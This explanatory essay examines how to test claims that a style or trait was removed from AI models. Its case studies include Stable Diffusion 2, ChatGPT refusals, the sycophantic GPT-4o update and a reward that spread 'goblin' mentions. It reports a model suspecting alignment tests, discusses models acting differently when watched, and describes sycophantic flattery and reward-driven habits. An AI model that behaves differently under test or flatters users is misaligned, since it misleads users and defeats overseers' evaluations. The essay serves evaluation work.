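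Finally, a refusal can look like lost ability. Liu and colleagues include a plain black image among the possible outputs of an edited model. A detector that checks only for Van Gogh's style would count that image as a success. Testers should report refusals and blank images separately, and leave them out of any estimate of what the model can produce. To make a claim about the model itself, they should also run it without its filters.

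### Behaving differently under test

A chatbot may also recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. But if a chatbot flatters users only when it thinks a conversation is real, a set of fifty artificial questions could give a false pass.

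A tester can make the test resemble ordinary use, for example by replaying real conversations with users' consent and varying their length and subject, and then compare the results with a sample of replies from the deployed service. This is better than comparing replies in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. If 96% of replies mention a test, only 4% are left to compare them with, and the model might suspect a test in those too without writing so.

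### Do several detectors solve the problem?

One reply to all this is that an edit might fool one detector, but would find it hard to fool several different ones at once. How much several detectors help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss a share m of the pictures that show the style, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

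m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two detectors each miss 20% of the pictures in the style, both miss 4% of those pictures when their errors are independent and 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. When the correlation is 1, they miss the same 20%, so the second detector adds nothing.

Many style detectors are closely related. CSD, ArtSavant and the prototypical network of Su and colleagues all build on CLIP, so an edit that hides a style from CLIP could affect all three. Some papers also use the same detector. *ActErase* and Lu and colleagues both took their style classifier from UnlearnDiffAtk, an earlier work on attacks, so any agreement between their results comes partly from the shared classifier.

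That classifier was trained on WikiArt. Liu and colleagues found that it did worse on generated pictures and on real pictures from other sources. The WikiArt classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested also did worse on generated pictures. The errors Liu and colleagues found were mostly failures to recognize Van Goghs, and the classifier rarely labeled other pictures as Van Goghs.

Even separately trained detectors can share mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to an image that fooled one network could also fool another trained on different examples. Agreement among detectors is therefore good evidence only if they differ in both design and training data, as would a CLIP-based method, a multimodal model with a separate image encoder, and a blind panel of people. The tester should collect pictures from edited models that people agree show the style, then measure how often the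 detectors miss the same ones.

If the tester counts a picture as showing the style whenever any detector flags it, there will be fewer false passes but more false alarms. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of style-free pictures would together flag about 14% of them, if their errors were independent. The tester should measure this combined rate on style-free pictures and correct for it.

### What a sceptical tester would demand

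An outside tester who doubts a removal claim should ask for conditions that the developer can't tune in advance.

1. The tester keeps the prompts and at least one detector secret. A public leaderboard such as *eval-unlearn* makes methods easier to compare, but also tells developers which scores to improve. To show later that nobody changed the prompts, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about their contents, and release the prompts after the test.
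2. The developer gets a limited number of attempts, and the tester reports all of them. If each version of a failed edit has a 10% chance of a false pass, a developer who submits twenty independent versions has an 88% chance of at least one. Each new attempt should use new prompts.
3. The tester preregisters the analysis, which means publishing it before seeing any results. The plan should state the removal claim, the rule for choosing artists, the thresholds and the treatment of refusals.
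4. The developer provides the unedited model, with the same settings and without filters. The tester needs it as a baseline, and to check that the secret detector can recognise the style in the model's own pictures.

A developer may reasonably refuse to hand over the weights of an unreleased model. The tester could then run both models on the developer's machines, provided the developer can't see the prompts or alter the outputs. If the developer won't allow that, the tester can report how often the style appeared in the edited model's outputs, but can't tell whether the edit removed the style.

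## What released models have shown

Outside testers rarely get those conditions. More often, the first sign that a released model has lost a style is that users complain about its loss. Their reports are realistic because they are using their own prompts for their own purposes. But developers usually change many things between releases, and users tend to post whatever surprised them, so the reports are a poor guide to how often a style appears or why it disappeared.

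### Greg Rutkowski and Stable Diffusion 2

Greg Rutkowski is a digital artist who paints fantasy scenes. By 2022, many people were adding his name to Stable Diffusion prompts as shorthand for a high-quality picture. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) quotes him calling the volume of AI work made with his name "terrifying". Stability AI released version 2 that November, and users soon found that his name no longer produced pictures much like his.

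Somepalli and colleagues later confirmed this with CSD, which compares generated pictures with an average of the artist's own. Version 1.4 captured the styles of Rutkowski, Ruan Jia and Amano, but those styles were nearly absent from version 2.1. Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov still scored high in 2.1, so the model hadn't lost artists' styles in general. But every prompt named the artist, so the low scores support only the ordinary-use claim.

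Somepalli and colleagues suggest that Stability AI either left some of these artists out of the training data or made the model unlearn them, citing a Decrypt news article. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied filtering out artists in The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). Fortune (2022) and PetaPixel reported similar denials, but both took them from The Verge, so all three reports rest on one statement by an interested party. Mostaque didn't answer when The Verge asked whether the company made the changes to reduce its legal risk.

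Mostaque blamed the text encoder, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Version 1 encoded prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, whose undisclosed training data he said had "loads of celebrities and artists". Version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data with far fewer of both. If he is right, the image generator may have learned from Rutkowski's pictures, but his name no longer gives it a useful signal. Changing the encoder can have this effect. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) edited only Stable Diffusion's text encoder to remove 50 artists' styles at once, and the CLIP score fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

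*Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*, a commentary from the time in The Algorithmic Bridge, claimed without citing a source that Stability AI had kept famous modern artists' pictures but deleted their names from the captions. It also claimed that the encoder no longer recognised any artist, living or dead, which is hard to reconcile with Seurat's high score in version 2.1.

The change of text encoder is the best-supported explanation for why Stable Diffusion 2 was worse at imitating Greg Rutkowski's style, but the training data changed too. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that version 2's filter for adult content had also removed many harmless pictures of people. The filter could have removed some of Rutkowski's pictures this way, without anyone targeting him. Stability AI then trained the model further with a looser filter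 to make version 2.1, which it described as much better at art styles. Both versions used OpenCLIP, so the encoder can't explain that improvement.

A tester could compare the explanations by searching for a learned word that brings back Rutkowski's style without changing the model's weights. If the model had learned his style and lost only the link to his name, the search should work much better for him than for a comparable painter absent from the training data.

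Mostaque had told users that they would need to "fine-tune back in" any artists they wanted. The Decrypt article that Somepalli and colleagues cite reported that AI artists had brought Rutkowski's style back. They did this with small add-on models, which are sets of extra weights that a user loads alongside the main model.

The add-ons' success refutes only the loosest form of the relearning claim, that the style won't return after brief retraining. It doesn't refute the stricter version, which depends on how quickly the model relearns the style, or the no-trace claim, because the add-ons could have taught the model Rutkowski's style afresh. It also doesn't refute the ordinary-use claim, which concerns prompts to the unmodified model. Users didn't need an add-on anyway, because they could keep using version 1.4.

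### Refusals and the Studio Ghibli pictures

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people began uploading photographs and asking for versions in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The photographs supplied the faces and poses but not the style, so the model must have learned the style in training.

In the system card it published on 25 March, OpenAI acknowledges that the model can produce pictures resembling some artists' work when a prompt names the artist. In the same passage, it introduces the refusal for living artists' styles. This rule probably wasn't a response to the Ghibli trend, because the card has the same date as the launch, although eWeek's headline described OpenAI as halting the trend. TechCrunch reported that the rule didn't cover studio styles such as Ghibli's.

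A refusal is weak evidence of what the image generator can or can't do. The chat model can decline a request before the generator runs, or a classifier can block the prompt at the next step, and either way there is no picture to examine. The refusal rule also covers every living artist, so a user should get the same refusal for an artist the model imitates perfectly as for one it never learned.

A third safeguard checks the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to produce banned content, such as sexual or violent images. Of these pictures, 22.0% broke OpenAI's rules. The safeguards caught 96.1% of those and missed 27, or 0.9% of all the pictures generated. A tester who saw only what reached users would have underestimated by a factor of about 25 how often the model made pictures that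 broke the rules.

The product's "thinking" mode produced banned pictures only 6.7% of the time, because OpenAI had trained it to turn such requests into acceptable ones. After the safeguards, 0.8% of its pictures would still have reached users. Users would have seen almost no difference between the two modes, although the other mode made banned pictures three times as often. The lower rate in thinking mode isn't evidence of lost ability either, since a model can learn to redirect a request that it could still fulfil.

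None of these figures concern artists' styles. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports results for nine categories of banned content, none of which is style imitation. Neither 2026 card has a section on living artists, so they don't show whether the 2025 rule still applies or how often requests get past it. Testers could ask ChatGPT for living artists' styles and count the refusals, but that would measure OpenAI's policy rather than the model's ability to produce those styles.

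### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the update.

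The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because people often like agreeable replies. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The expert testers' unease was justified, which is a reason to include people in tests for a persona. But this is one case, and it became public because the launch went wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble, so nobody outside the company can estimate their false-alarm rate.

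OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage from the sycophantic GPT-4o update, then restored an earlier version of the model. This is different from erasing a trait, because the earlier version had never gone through the update's training and so couldn't contain traces of it. It could still be sycophantic for other reasons, and later measurements suggest that GPT-4o was.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the most recent GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in the main model's replies to free users than in GPT-4o's, and 75% less common for paying users. The card gives no score for the withdrawn GPT-4o update, so these figures measure progress since the rollback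 but not the effect of the rollback itself.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the test results came from the same kind of scoring, part of the measured improvement could reflect a shift to flattery that the scorer misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that targeting sycophancy this way could teach models to flatter people without their noticing, though it considers a shift to subtler flattery a large short-term improvement. The tests on real traffic address the concern that the fixed conversations were unrepresentative, but not the concern that the scorer misses some flattery.

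Surge AI, a company that ran its own comparison of the models, reported that some users missed the old personality and found GPT-5 stiff and robotic. OpenAI then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. How reassuring this is depends on what the tests counted as sycophancy, since "Good question" is harmless when the question is good but becomes flattery if the model writes it every time.

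### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much narrower habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. Much of the increase came from "Nerdy", a persona that users could select. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of the total but accounted for 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest.

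OpenAI traced the model's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward it had used to train the nerdy persona. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. During training, goblins also became more common in replies where the model had no instruction to be nerdy. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own replies as training examples.

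OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. That drop is not evidence that the model had changed, because if two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy replies, removing the persona would eliminate most of them even with identical weights. GPT-5.5 never offered the persona, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

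OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want "to let the creatures run free". The instruction may support a claim about how the model behaves in ordinary use of Codex, but it can't support a claim about the model's weights.

A word is unusually easy to test for because a program can count it. But OpenAI found that the goblin habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A test that counted only goblins could pass a model that had switched to raccoons. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but the post gives no results for a model trained entirely after those changes.

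### Cause, rate and permanence

OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is more convincing than any explanation of the disappearance of Rutkowski's style because the company could inspect its rewards and training data. Such access doesn't always reveal the cause. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI could say only that each may have contributed. To be more certain, the company would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

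Complaints also don't show how common a trait is. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them posted a flattering reply each week, there would be 5,000 posts a week. Samples of real traffic are much better evidence, but OpenAI published mostly relative changes. A 175% increase in replies mentioning goblins could be a rise from four in a million to 11 in a million, or from four in a hundred to 11 in a hundred.

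How long a removal lasts depends partly on who holds the weights. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, and users had no copy to go back to. Stability AI couldn't recall Stable Diffusion 1.4 or stop people from retraining version 2. But control over the weights protects users only until the next release, as the goblins in GPT-5.5 showed. A removal claim about a hosted product should name the model version, and the developer should repeat the tests whenever that version changes.
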